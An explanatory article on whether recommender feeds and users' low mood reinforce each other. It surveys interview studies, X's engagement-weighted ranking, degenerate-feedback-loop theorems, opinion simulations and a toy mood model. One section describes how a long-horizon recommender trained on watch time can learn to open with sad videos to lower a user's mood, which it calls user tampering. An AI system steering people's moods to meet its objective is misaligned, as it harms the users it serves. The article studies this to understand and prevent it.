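# Feedback loops between recommended content and users' mood

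## How a recommender and a user's mood could feed each other

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items a person sees next from more material than anyone could look through. TikTok's "For You" feed, Instagram's "Explore" page and X's "For You" feed all use one. These systems learn from what people do with the items they are shown. The items may also change how people feel, and so what they do with the next ones. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's output comes back to it as input.

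A user's low mood may change what a recommender shows her, and those recommendations may then lower her mood further. Suppose someone opens a video app after a bad day to take her mind off it. She is slower to swipe away a video about loneliness than she was with videos about recipes and football. The ranking system records the extra seconds as interest and shows her more videos about loneliness. She lingers on some of those too, and an hour later she feels worse than when she started.

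For *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 young people in the UK about screenshots of their own feeds. A 19-year-old woman gave a similar account. She would go on Instagram for a break, hesitate over a couple of videos that reflected how she was feeling, "and then it just spirals". The interviews also included a pleasant version of this loop, in which comforting videos strengthened a sense of belonging.

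Interviews can show that users experience something like a spiral, but it is harder to tell from them whether the feed causes it. The interviewees could not see how their feeds were ranked, and someone whose mood was sinking for other reasons might well describe the same experience.

### Three links, any of which could be missing

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, suggest a way to make the suspicion testable. Researchers have defined the three older terms in so many ways that their findings no longer compare. Stray and his co-authors would rather measure what a user engages with, what the recommender shows and what the user thinks (under which they include emotions), and then ask whether each one causes a change in the next. With mood in the place of thought, a spiral of sad content needs three things to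 be true:

- **Content changes mood.** Sad videos leave the viewer in a lower mood than other videos would have.
- **Mood changes dwelling.** A person in a low mood stays longer on sad videos than the same person would on a better day.
- **Dwelling changes ranking.** The extra seconds move similar videos up the feed.

The spiral requires all three links. If sad videos don't lower mood, the feed may fill with them without making the viewer feel worse. If mood doesn't affect how long the viewer dwells on a video, a worse mood adds nothing to the signal the feed receives. If the ranking ignores dwell time, lingering on sad videos can't by itself change what the feed recommends.

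Of the three links, the platform designs only the one from dwelling to ranking. The other two depend on human psychology. Even if all three links are real, the effect may not keep growing. Stray and colleagues expect any such loop to level off at some point, because recommenders mix in other material, people have limited time, and friends and family influence them too. In 2023, they judged that researchers had demonstrated each link somewhere, but mostly with small effects and with measures too different to combine into evidence of a complete loop. They also caution that a small average effect could hide a large one in a few people, or one that builds up over months.

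The nearest thing to a test of both psychological links together is a study of ordinary web browsing. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, had 102 people each read two web pages, either very negative or neutral. Those who read the negative pages reported a worse mood afterwards. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages visited more negative pages than the others, by a bit under half a standard deviation.

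That looks like a loop, as the two researchers call it. But they assigned pages, not moods, so the pages could have affected later browsing in some other way, such as by leaving a story unfinished. Their two earlier studies did measure mood before people browsed, and a worse mood was associated with more negative pages. The association was weak, with standardized coefficients of roughly 0.08 and 0.10, and only just statistically significant in each study. Participants also chose their own pages when they browsed, so the experiment could not show what a recommender would add to the loop.

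*Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, a paper on sadness in clinical depression, offers self-verification as one explanation for why an unhappy person would stay with unhappy material. On this account, people find it rewarding to have their view of themselves confirmed, even when that view is bleak. The support it cites is indirect, such as findings that people with depression use sad music to dwell on negative thoughts and memories.

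### Mood, and its neighbours

People use "mood" loosely, and the argument depends on what it means. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, describes an earlier project that compared more than 100 academic definitions with the written answers of 106 people. Mood and emotion were best distinguished by how long the state lasts and whether it has an identifiable cause. An emotion is a short reaction to an event, while a mood is milder, more diffuse and longer-lasting, and the person often can't say what caused it. *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, a work on how people respond to sound, gives the length of a mood as hours or even days.

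A preference, unlike a mood, is a fairly lasting liking for a kind of content. Many cheerful people love sad films. Clinical depression is a disorder that *The pleasures of sad music*, a systematic review, characterizes by persistent unhappiness, often with an inability to feel pleasure. Feeling low for an evening is not a sign of depression, though people with depression may respond more strongly to sad material than others do.

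A feedback loop needs something that lasts from one round to the next. The sadness from a single video may fade before the next one loads, but a mood can affect how the viewer experiences the next fifty. A mood also tends to lift by itself, while the recommender's record of what the person watched remains. Some of the young people whom Winstone and colleagues interviewed said that content tied to an old difficulty kept resurfacing after their circumstances had changed.

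Most formal work on these loops deals with preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) treats preferences as one component of a user's internal state and does not model the rest. Applying its results to mood takes an extra argument, because a mood can come and go within a day while a preference stays the same.

### How a feed ranks what people never said they liked

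Users send a recommender two kinds of signal. Explicit signals are deliberate, such as tapping a heart or choosing "Not Interested". Implicit signals are by-products of viewing, such as how long a video plays or whether the user pauses on a post (a "dwell"). Together they make up most of what the industry calls engagement, the measured behaviour that a recommender learns to predict or increase.

X has published enough code to show how such signals become an order of posts. The company released it in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. According to the documentation from X (2026), a neural network takes in the user's history of engagement and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions. They include liking, replying, sharing and dwelling, as well as blocking the author and reporting the post. The score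 is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a dwell 0.5 and a block −5. A sad post with a 2% chance of a like, a 60% chance of a dwell and a 1% chance of a block scores 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.27. A cooking post with a 10% chance of a like, a 25% chance of a dwell and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.125 − 0.005 = 0.22. The sad post ranks first because the user is more likely to dwell on it, even though they are only one-fifth as likely to like it.

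The recommender can select a sad post without a label marking it as "sad" if the post resembles others on which this user, or users with a similar history, have paused.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* reports that an earlier version of X's code, released when the company was called Twitter, appeared not to predict implicit actions such as dwelling. It describes this as a good thing, because ranking by such actions would amplify what people "can't help rubbernecking" even if they would never share it. X's 2026 code does predict dwelling. TikTok (2023) openly gives watching a longer video to the end as an example of a strong indicator of interest.

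TikTok also concedes that personalization can make the feed increasingly uniform, and it mixes in other material to prevent that. The feed generally won't show two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. This rule does little about mood, since videos with different creators and sounds can all be sad. Users can object to what they are shown. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with their own accounts and found that the feed responded, though unwanted topics often came back once they stopped objecting.

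A few services ask users for their mood. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) gives several examples, including a feature on the music service Deezer that builds playlists from a mood the listener deliberately selects.

### Firullo's "cursed equilibrium"

Watch time reduces very different experiences to one number. Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) call this "flattening" in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, which reports on design workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. One participant complained that platforms cannot tell whether a video satisfies or enrages a viewer, and described getting sucked into watching and "reveling in self-hatred". These are users' theories about systems they can't inspect, but the published formula supports them on this point, because it counts dwell time the same way whatever the viewer feels.

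While Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral candidate in information science at Cornell University, was struggling with an eating disorder, Instagram kept showing her videos about food and exercise when she had come to be entertained. In an interview for Rand and Hendrix's *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (2025), she argued that platforms use engagement as a proxy for happiness, which they can't measure, and that it is a bad proxy because it doesn't distinguish enjoyment from obsession. In her account, obsessive viewing sends an especially strong signal, so the feed shows more of the same and the obsession deepens.

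She calls the result a "cursed equilibrium". In the interview, the phrase means little more than an escalating loop, but its narrower meaning in game theory arguably suits her case better. A player in a cursed equilibrium underestimates how much other players' actions depend on what those players privately know. A platform that treats every long view as enjoyment makes a similar mistake, because it ignores how the user's mood may have affected their viewing.

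Firullo also argues that posts can be "individually okay" but "jointly harmful." A smoothie recipe is harmless, as is a video on strengthening the abdominal muscles, but she holds that such posts do harm when the feed shows them one after another to someone with an eating disorder. Moderation that judges each post separately will miss this, and ranking can miss it too. X designed its model so that a post's score does not depend on the other candidates in the batch. The user's viewing history does affect the score, but as evidence of interest, and nothing in the formula treats the twentieth diet video as worse than the first.

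Firullo's account remains a hypothesis, and the interview gives no measurements. It also concerns obsession more than sadness, and a person can linger over a sad video without compulsion. She doesn't think the harm is deliberate. Happy users come back, so she thinks platforms have an interest in fixing the mismatch, which she blames on unsophisticated algorithms. But platforms may also have a financial reason to leave it in place. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jimenez Duran and Stalinski, 2024) shows that an ad-funded platform can profit from content that harms its users, provided the content goes together with more time on the platform. Leaving network effects aside, this incentive disappears in the model under paid subscriptions, because harmful content makes people less willing to pay.

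### Prediction, or a reason to change the user

Firullo's clumsy algorithm and the economists' profitable harm point to two different mechanisms. To tell them apart, researchers describe a feed as a decision process. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines the parts of this process. The *state* is what the recommender has on record about the user, such as clicks by category over the last hour and the last day. An *action* is the item or batch of items it shows. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, usually by some measure of engagement. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, and the *discount factor*, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for every state.

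The recommender's record of a user does not include mood. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students, Alice and Bob, to show how such a record can miss why people click. Both click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, yet Alice is more likely to open the next article on national politics. The recommender cannot observe the reasons behind users' clicks, even though its recommendations may change them.

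Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user in an ordinary mood watches a cooking video for 30 seconds and a sad one for 20. In a low mood, she still watches a cooking video for 30 seconds but watches a sad one for 50. One sad video puts her in a low mood for the rest of the session.

A myopic policy, one with a discount factor of zero, maximizes only the response to the next item. It keeps showing her cooking videos because 30 is more than 20. If she arrives in a low mood and her first few pauses reveal it, the same policy switches to sad videos because 50 is more than 30, and this helps to keep her mood low.

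A long-horizon policy maximizes the sum of discounted rewards over many steps. With three videos to show and a discount factor of 0.9, three cooking videos are worth 30 + 27 + 24.3 = 81.3, and three sad ones are worth 20 + 45 + 40.5 = 105.5. So the best policy opens with a sad video for a user who was feeling fine, because the gain from the next two videos outweighs the loss on the first. The same is true for any discount factor above about 0.37. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and reward, can arrive at this policy without anyone programming it, because sessions that began with a sad video ended with more watch time.

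A loop can therefore arise as a side effect of prediction, when a system only gives people what they currently respond to. It can also arise because changing the user helps the system meet its objective, the situation behind what Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. Carroll and colleagues note that recommenders have traditionally been myopic and that training for long-term engagement is a growing trend. Making a system myopic removes the second kind of loop but can leave the first. In their simulations, a myopic policy also moved users' preferences, though less than one trained by reinforcement learning did.

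Both policies in the example show sad videos to a user who is already low, so she can't tell them apart. They differ only in how they treat a user who opened the app in an ordinary mood.

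## Degenerate feedback loops: when repeated exposure pushes interest to extremes

The user in the three-video example had only two moods, ordinary and low, so the loop could not change her mood very much. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modeled a user's interest in an item as a quantity with no maximum or minimum. They worked out when repeatedly showing the item would drive that interest without limit away from its starting point, and they call such a loop degenerate.

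### Interest as a moving quantity

The model represents the user's interest in item a at step t as a number, μ_t(a), which is large and positive if she is keen on the item and negative if she dislikes it. An item can be a single video or a whole category, such as videos about break-ups. At each step the recommender shows her a few items, she clicks on some or none of them, and the recommender updates its estimates of what she likes. Jiang and colleagues assume that her interests can change too, whereas much of the theory of recommenders treats them as fixed. In their main example, clicking on an item raises her interest in it, and seeing it without clicking lowers her interest.

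To see what exposure does by itself, suppose the system shows one item over and over. In the simplest version, interest changes by a fixed proportion k and a constant b at each step:

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) μ_t + b

If b = 0 and k = 0.01, interest grows in magnitude by 1% a step. After 500 steps, an interest of 0.1 becomes 0.1 × 1.01^500, or about 14.5, and an interest of −0.1 becomes about −14.5, so two users who started with similar interests end up far apart. If k is −0.01, the initial 0.1 shrinks to less than 0.001. In general, interest settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0. When k is above 0, interest moves away from that value exponentially unless it starts exactly there.

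In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues convert interest, μ, into a chance of clicking with the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^−μ). An interest of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of a click and 5 gives 99.3%. At 14.5, the chance of not clicking is less than one in a million. Growth beyond about 5 therefore makes almost no difference to what the user does. The results also hold when interest has upper and lower limits, in which case degeneracy means that interest moves ever closer to a limit.

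### Two theorems

People are less regular than this, so the general model adds chance:

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t)

The step f depends on the current interest and a new random number, ξ_t. Jiang and colleagues define two degrees of degeneracy, both based on the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ between the user's current and initial interests. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all items.

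Interest is *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1,

lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ as t → ∞.

The distance eventually passes any level one cares to name, though it may shrink again in between. Interest is *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1,

lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ as t → ∞.

Here the distance passes any level and, from some point on, stays beyond it.

The first theorem gives conditions for weak degeneracy when the system keeps showing the same item. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the next step from μ is no greater than x. Interest degenerates weakly if F is continuous at x = 0 for every μ and there is some threshold μ° such that

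F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ°, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°.

Interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. Within a bounded range, continuity keeps those chances and the step sizes above some positive minimum. From anywhere between −B and B, a long enough run of steps in one direction would therefore carry interest out of that range. Such a run has at least some fixed positive probability, so with unlimited attempts it is certain to happen.

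The second theorem establishes strong degeneracy under two additional conditions. No single step may exceed a fixed size c, and for some ε > 0, the average step f̄(μ) must be greater than ε once interest is high enough and less than −ε once it is low enough. Then μ_t goes to +∞ or to −∞ with probability 1. The cap on step size lets the random ups and downs average out, while the steady outward push adds up. Once interest is far enough from the middle, it has better than even odds of never coming back, so it eventually leaves for good, in a direction that can depend on a few early clicks.

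The first result depends only on which changes are possible at each step, not on the average change, so it applies even to an interest that nearly always returns to the middle. Such an interest will eventually reach any extreme, but this could take longer than a human lifetime. Strong degeneracy is much closer to what people fear from a feed, and it requires an outward push that persists however extreme the interest becomes.

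### Five recommenders and 100 items

Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, with starting interests drawn at random between −1 and 1. The system showed five items at each of 5,000 steps, and the user clicked on each with the probability given by the logistic curve. Each item had its own drift δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Clicking on an item added δ to the user's interest in it, and ignoring it subtracted δ. They ran the simulation 30 times for each of five recommenders and measured speed as the distance the user's interests moved divided by the number of steps.

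| Recommender | Which five items it shows | Speed of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest drift δ | Fastest |
| Oracle | Those in which the user's true current interest is highest | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates, after drawing a plausible rate for each from past clicks | Third |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Those with the highest click rates, after adding a bonus for items it has seldom shown | Fourth |
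| Random | Any five | Slowest |

Under every system except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. Much of the difference in speed comes from how often each item appears. Random choice spreads 25,000 showings over 100 items, about 250 each, while a system that has narrowed to five items shows each of them up to 5,000 times.

In this simulation, interest goes to infinity only for items with a positive δ, about half of them, although Jiang and colleagues write that their second theorem implies this for every item. With a negative δ, a click lowers interest and an ignored showing raises it, as with a song that becomes tiresome with repetition. Interest then keeps returning to zero, and for δ = −0.01 it would typically stray only about 0.1 away. These items meet the conditions of the first theorem but not the second.

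They also describe the Optimal Oracle as maximizing clicks in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with their results. It picks items by drift alone, whether or not the user likes them, and it drove some of her interests towards extreme dislike, where she would hardly click.

### Accuracy, exploration and fresh items

In this model, the drift speeds up when a recommender predicts interest more accurately, which is what engineers normally want it to do. Jiang and colleagues assume that the items with the fastest upward growth eventually rise to the top of the user's interests, which they call the surfacing assumption. Once that has happened, a system that ranks by true interest shows those items at every step. The user clicks on them, her interest grows, and they become even more secure at the top of the ranking. A less accurate system sometimes shows other items, so the drift is slower.

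Exploration, which means showing items that don't currently look best, can speed up or slow down degeneration. Suppose a system can show only one item at a time, and a user's interest in item A is 0.9, with a drift of 0.002, while her interest in item B is 0.3, with a drift of 0.009. A perfectly accurate system always shows A, so it gets no data on how quickly her interest in B would grow. With a little noise in the ranking, B is shown a few times, her interest in B overtakes her interest in A, and her interests drift faster than before. With a lot of noise, the system shows so many different items that no interest grows quickly. When Jiang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the Oracle, degeneration first sped up, then slowed.

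Exploration does not prevent degeneration in a fixed pool, because even random choice shows every item repeatedly. A larger pool can delay degeneration: with 10,000 items and five shown per step, UCB needs 2,000 steps just to show each item once. For the two oracles, though, a larger pool made degeneration worse, because it was more likely to contain some very fast-drifting items.

Permanently preventing a degenerate feedback loop requires a cap on how often the user sees any one item, which in turn requires a pool that keeps growing. If the system shows five items per step and no item may appear more than N times, t steps require at least 5t/N different items. With a cap of 20, the system needs an average of one new item every four steps for as long as it runs. If the pool grows more slowly than that, some item will eventually exceed the cap.

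New items help only if the system shows them. In simulations of 10,000 steps, both oracles degenerated even when five new items arrived at every step, because they kept recommending the same older items. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating at that rate of growth. Random choice and UCB appeared to stop degenerating even when the pool grew only as the square root of time, but the counting argument implies that degeneration was only postponed.

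The steady supply of new uploads on a video app may not provide this remedy, because a user's interest can attach to a category rather than to a single video. If watching one break-up video raises her interest in break-up videos generally, the relevant item is the whole category, and the feed can show her that category thousands of times without repeating a video.

### One user, separate items and an assumed drift

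Jiang and colleagues name two main limitations. Nobody can observe interest directly, so any test needs a proxy for it. The model also treats items and users as independent, so watching one sad video doesn't change a user's interest in another unless both count as the same item, and users don't influence each other. The drift is also an assumption, since the theorems show what follows if interest has an outward push, and the simulation has that push built in. In this framework, the recommender can speed up or slow down a tendency in the user, but it does not create one.

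Later models relax some of these assumptions. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a system that learns as though users' preferences were fixed, even though its recommendations shift them towards the recommended content. They extended the analysis to many users and found that, despite this false assumption, the system learned what the population liked under certain conditions. The more it exploited what it had learned instead of exploring, the more it could polarize users.

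Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users over 1,000 steps, with 50 runs for each setting. Their changing quantity is an opinion x between −1 and 1. Each video has a stance s on the same scale, and a user watches a fraction w of it, which is larger when s and x lie on the same side of zero. The opinion then moves as follows:

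x_{t+1} = λ[w s + (1 − w) x_t] + (1 − λ) x_0

The last term pulls each user back towards her initial opinion, and λ, between 0 and 1, is her susceptibility to influence. In their main simulations λ is 0.9. Suppose a nearly neutral user, with x_0 = 0.1, sees only videos with the extreme stance of 1. By their formulas her opinion settles at about 0.91. With λ = 0.2, a value they also tried, it settles at about 0.25. The loop levels off in both cases, and the assumed susceptibility determines whether her opinion ends up near the extreme or near where it started.

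A λ of 0.9 makes people very easy to influence, since the first video alone would move this user from 0.1 to 0.60. Real viewers seem to be much more stable. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on naturalistic experiments on YouTube.

The range of available videos also mattered in Davidson and Ye's simulations. When every video took one of the two extreme stances, like and watch rates both exceeded 90% and opinions split towards the two ends. With three to nine stances, a neutral or mild video tended to go viral and drew opinions together. With 11 or more, most users found videos close to their existing opinions and changed little. That last result came from a recommender that still explored a fair amount. When it relied more heavily on each user's past engagement, a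 population that started out mostly neutral became more extreme even with 21 stances.

The calming effect of viral videos depends on their content. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, a shorter account of the same model, Davidson and Ye say they would expect a radicalized population if an extreme video went viral, although this never happened in their simulations.

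Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, started from records of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two further years of choices with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly, and varied how often people took a recommendation, from never to always. They measured how narrow each person's consumption was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when nearly all their consumption is of one item.

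Individuals' consumption narrowed over time however often they followed recommendations, even when they never did and the recommender had no influence. The narrowing therefore gives little support to Jiang and colleagues. Its more likely cause is the rule for unaided choices, under which 40% of the options come from the person's own past favourites. Demand across the whole population also became more concentrated, but at a slowing rate, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that it was approaching saturation "rather than diverging indefinitely". Some levelling off was inevitable, since the Gini coefficient, which measures concentration, cannot exceed 1.

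Users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who compares her current opinion with her original one and clicks less whenever the gap exceeds her tolerance. If she starts by clicking on 90% of recommendations and divides that rate by 1.2 each time, she clicks on about 15% after ten cuts. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would carry her past her tolerance, her click rate falls to zero with probability 1. If no one else influences her, her opinion then returns to where it began, but friends who keep clicking still pass some of the recommender's influence to her.

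This defence is demanding for the user, who has to remember what she originally thought and notice how far she has moved. A drift that stays within her tolerance never triggers it, and when it is triggered, she gives up the recommendations altogether.

### The missing extremes

In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, Trilling (2024) argues that models of filter bubbles and echo chambers, when extrapolated, imply full radicalization within a short time, yet recommenders have been in use for many years and most people are not radicals. The same objection applies to the first theorem. If repeated exposure drove interest to extremes under such mild conditions, extreme interests should be widespread by now.

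Trilling offers three reasons why feedback loops may not push interest to extremes. Some loops correct themselves, because a user who gets too much sport loses interest and clicks on something else, and the system then recommends less sport. Effects also level off, since the hundredth video on a subject may change someone far less than the first. And, as Stray and colleagues also pointed out, the feed is never the only influence on a user.

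Each of these removes something that strong degeneracy needs. Boredom makes the average step negative at high levels of interest, where the second theorem requires it to stay positive. If the effect of each showing shrinks towards zero, the average step no longer stays above any fixed ε. Outside influences act like the anchor in Davidson and Ye's formula. The theorems' conditions probably fail for most people and most subjects.

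Another explanation is that people don't take everything they are offered. Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated 600 users choosing among political videos. When users started with one far-right video and then chose at random from the recommendations, the far-right share of those recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users chose according to their own tastes, they never picked extreme videos more often than those tastes alone would predict. This could explain why studies using automated accounts find extreme material more readily than studies of real viewers do. But users' tastes were fixed in the simulation, so it did not test what happens when watching changes them, which is Jiang and colleagues' concern.

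Platforms may also limit extremes because doing so benefits their business. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) tested ways to counter such loops on a large working video recommender. Reducing exposure to potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%.

The objection is strong against the claim that loops normally produce runaway growth. It is much weaker against the claim that a loop can level off at a harmful point, or run away in only a few people. Trilling accepts that radicalized fringe groups exist and that loops sometimes spin out of control. What happens in a loop of sad content depends largely on whether the viewer gets bored. Someone who has seen too much football looks for something else, but a person in a low mood may not tire of sad videos as quickly.

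## A feedback loop with mood in it

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user who stops seeing an item keeps the interest she has built up in it. A low mood, by contrast, usually lifts by itself. It also can't keep falling indefinitely, and a phone call or a good night's sleep can change it while the app is closed.

In *The dynamics of emotions in online interaction* (2016), Garcia, Kappas and colleagues measured a quick version of this recovery. In two of their experiments, 144 people read online forum threads, some cheerful, some bleak and a few neutral, and rated how they felt after each one. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant) and separated the effect of the thread from the return to baseline. Feelings returned towards a near-neutral baseline at a rate of 0.367 a minute, fast enough to halve a disturbance in about two minutes,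 while the thread shifted them in the direction of its tone by roughly 0.14 a minute.

On those figures, the feelings of someone who read only negative threads would sink about a third of the way to the bottom of the scale, then level off as recovery offset the effect of further reading. The figures are for passing emotions, though, and a mood that lasts for hours or days must recover much more slowly.

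The condition for strong degeneracy is an average push outwards that persists however extreme the state becomes. Even slow recovery can break this condition, because the pull back grows as mood gets further from its usual level, while the push from the feed can't grow once every video is sad. Beyond some point the pull is stronger. Recovery therefore prevents degeneracy, as long as a wholly sad feed can't by itself hold someone at the very bottom. A floor under mood would not be enough, because Jiang and colleagues also count a state that moves ever closer to its limit as degenerate.

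### A minimal model

A little algebra shows what the loop can do instead. The model here is an illustration with invented numbers, not one fitted to data.

Let x be the user's lowness, meaning how far her mood is below its usual level, from 0 (her ordinary mood) to 1 (as low as it can go). Let s be the share of her feed that is sad, and let each step be a day on which she uses the app. Then

x(next) = (1 − r)x + a·s

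s = s0 + g·x, up to a maximum of 1

Here r is the fraction of her lowness that lifts in a day, a is how much a wholly sad feed would add to it in a day, and s0 is the sad share of her feed when she feels fine. The strength with which the sad share rises with her lowness is g. It combines the effect of mood on dwelling with the effect of dwelling on ranking, so it is zero if either is missing. This feed responds only to her current behaviour, as a myopic policy would.

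Her mood stops changing when the day's recovery, r·x, equals the day's push from the feed, a(s0 + g·x). Solving for x gives the resting point:

x = a·s0 / (r − a·g)

This is the linear equation that Jiang and colleagues used for interest, with k = a·g − r and b = a·s0. As with interest, the state settles only if k is negative, meaning a·g is less than r.

Suppose something outside the feed lowers her mood by a small, lasting amount d. The sad share of her feed rises by g·d, and in time those extra sad videos lower her mood by a further a·g·d/r. The ratio a·g/r is the *loop gain*, the size of each further drop relative to the one before it. With a gain of 2/3, the further drops are 2/3 of d, then 4/9 of d, and so on, so the total drop, including the first, is 3d. With a gain of 1 or more, the further drops never shrink, and they stop only when the sad share of her feed reaches its cap.

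With r = 0.3, a = 0.2 and s0 = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Feed's response to mood, g | Loop gain | Resting lowness | Sad share of the feed at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 100% |

With g = 1, the user ends up three times as low as she would with a feed that did not adjust to her mood, and she sees three times as many sad videos. Her mood and the feed both settle at steady levels, so a researcher who looked only for an accelerating decline might conclude that there was no loop.

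With g = 1.5, the effect of the extra sad videos exactly cancels her recovery, and the sad videos she would have seen anyway add 0.02 to her lowness every day. If she starts in her ordinary mood, her lowness reaches 0.6 after 30 days, when every video is sad. After that the share of sad videos can't rise, and her lowness levels off at a/r, or about 0.67.

### Trouble from outside, and slower recovery

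Life outside the app enters the first equation as another push. If a stressful job adds 0.03 to her lowness every day, her resting lowness rises from 0.067 to 0.167 when g = 0, and from 0.20 to 0.50 when g = 1. The feed triples the effect of the stress on her mood, even though it didn't cause the stress.

The loop also makes a single bad day last longer. A sudden drop in mood takes about two days to shrink by half when g = 0, three when g = 0.5 and seven when g = 1. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* describes a similar pattern, known as critical slowing down, in which a spell of hopelessness takes longer to pass as a person gets closer to a tipping point. Slower recovery might give some warning that the loop gain is approaching 1, but it would not show that the feed was responsible, since anything that reduced r would have the same effect. Researchers would also need frequent mood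 reports, which are still rare.

In the model, the feed responds only to today's mood, whereas a real recommender also uses older viewing. Suppose the feed instead responds to a running average of the user's lowness, in which each new day counts for 10%. With g = 1, her resting lowness is still 0.20, but after a long period below that level she needs about 17 days to get halfway back to it, compared with seven when the feed responds only to today's mood.

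People also differ in how they recover. *Dynamics of affect modulation in neurodevelopmental disorders (DynAMoND)* outlines the DynAffect model, which describes a person's feelings by the "home base" they return to, how much they vary, and how strongly they are pulled back. The strength of that pull corresponds to r. With g = 1, reducing r from 0.3 to 0.25 doubles the user's resting lowness from 0.20 to 0.40. A modest difference in recovery can therefore have a large effect when the loop gain is already high, and an average over all users could easily hide it.

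The feed's straight-line response is probably the least realistic part of the model. Suppose instead that the feed stays 10% sad until her lowness reaches 0.3, then becomes entirely sad. Her lowness now has two resting points, 0.067 and 0.67, and where she ends up depends on where she starts. A bad week that took her past 0.3 could leave her at 0.67 long after the cause had gone. *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* doesn't involve a feed, but it explores a related idea about depression itself, that people may switch between two stable states.

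### How large might the gain be?

The browsing studies by Kelly and Sharot allow a very rough estimate of the loop gain when people choose their own pages. In the larger study, people whose mood was one standard deviation worse browsed pages that were about 0.10 standard deviations more negative. People whose pages were one standard deviation more negative reported a mood about 0.09 standard deviations worse afterwards, adjusted for their mood beforehand. The product, a·g, is about 0.009 for one session. If 30% of a low mood lifts between sessions, as in the invented example, the loop gain is 0.03 and the loop deepens a low mood by about 3%.

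A recommender would have to make that loop more than 30 times stronger for it to run away. This estimate could be well off. It is an average based on correlations, which tend to look weaker than they are when mood or the tone of a page is measured with error, and the recovery rate is a guess. Still, the estimate gives no reason to think that ordinary browsing has a gain close to 1, so most of the gain in any runaway loop would have to come from the ranking or from unusually sensitive users.

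### Is it her mood or her taste?

Now suppose that only her interest changes. The more sad videos she sees, the more she likes them, but they don't worsen her mood. If her interest never fades, r is zero and there is no resting point. Any positive response by the feed, however weak, eventually leads to a feed of only sad videos. This makes the interest loop more likely to run away than the mood loop, although it may not harm the user.

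Interests can fade too. Davidson and Ye included a pull back to each user's original opinion, and a similar pull on interests would give them a level to return to. Moods and interests would then differ mainly in how long they take to recover, with moods taking days and interests perhaps months.

Viewing data alone would look much the same in both cases, with more sad videos and more time spent on them. Asking users how they feel is the obvious way to tell the loops apart. Temporarily removing the sad videos would also affect the two loops differently.

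In the mood model, a user with a lowness of 0.20 who sees no sad videos for five days recovers to about 0.03. If a few sad videos then reappear, she should linger on them only slightly longer than she did before the loop began. In the interest model without fading, she lingers on them as long as she did just before the five-day break. An experimenter would have to choose the returning videos at random, because otherwise the recommender's record of her old viewing would bring back the same ones under either model.

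The other sign is whether she starts lingering on sad videos about unrelated things. Someone interested in break-ups has no particular reason to watch a video about a dying dog, but someone in a low mood might watch it. A general interest in sadness would also spread to unrelated topics, so this test works best together with the removal test. A bad day at work is also informative because, in the mood model, it makes her linger on sad videos before the feed has changed, which a change of interest alone wouldn't explain.

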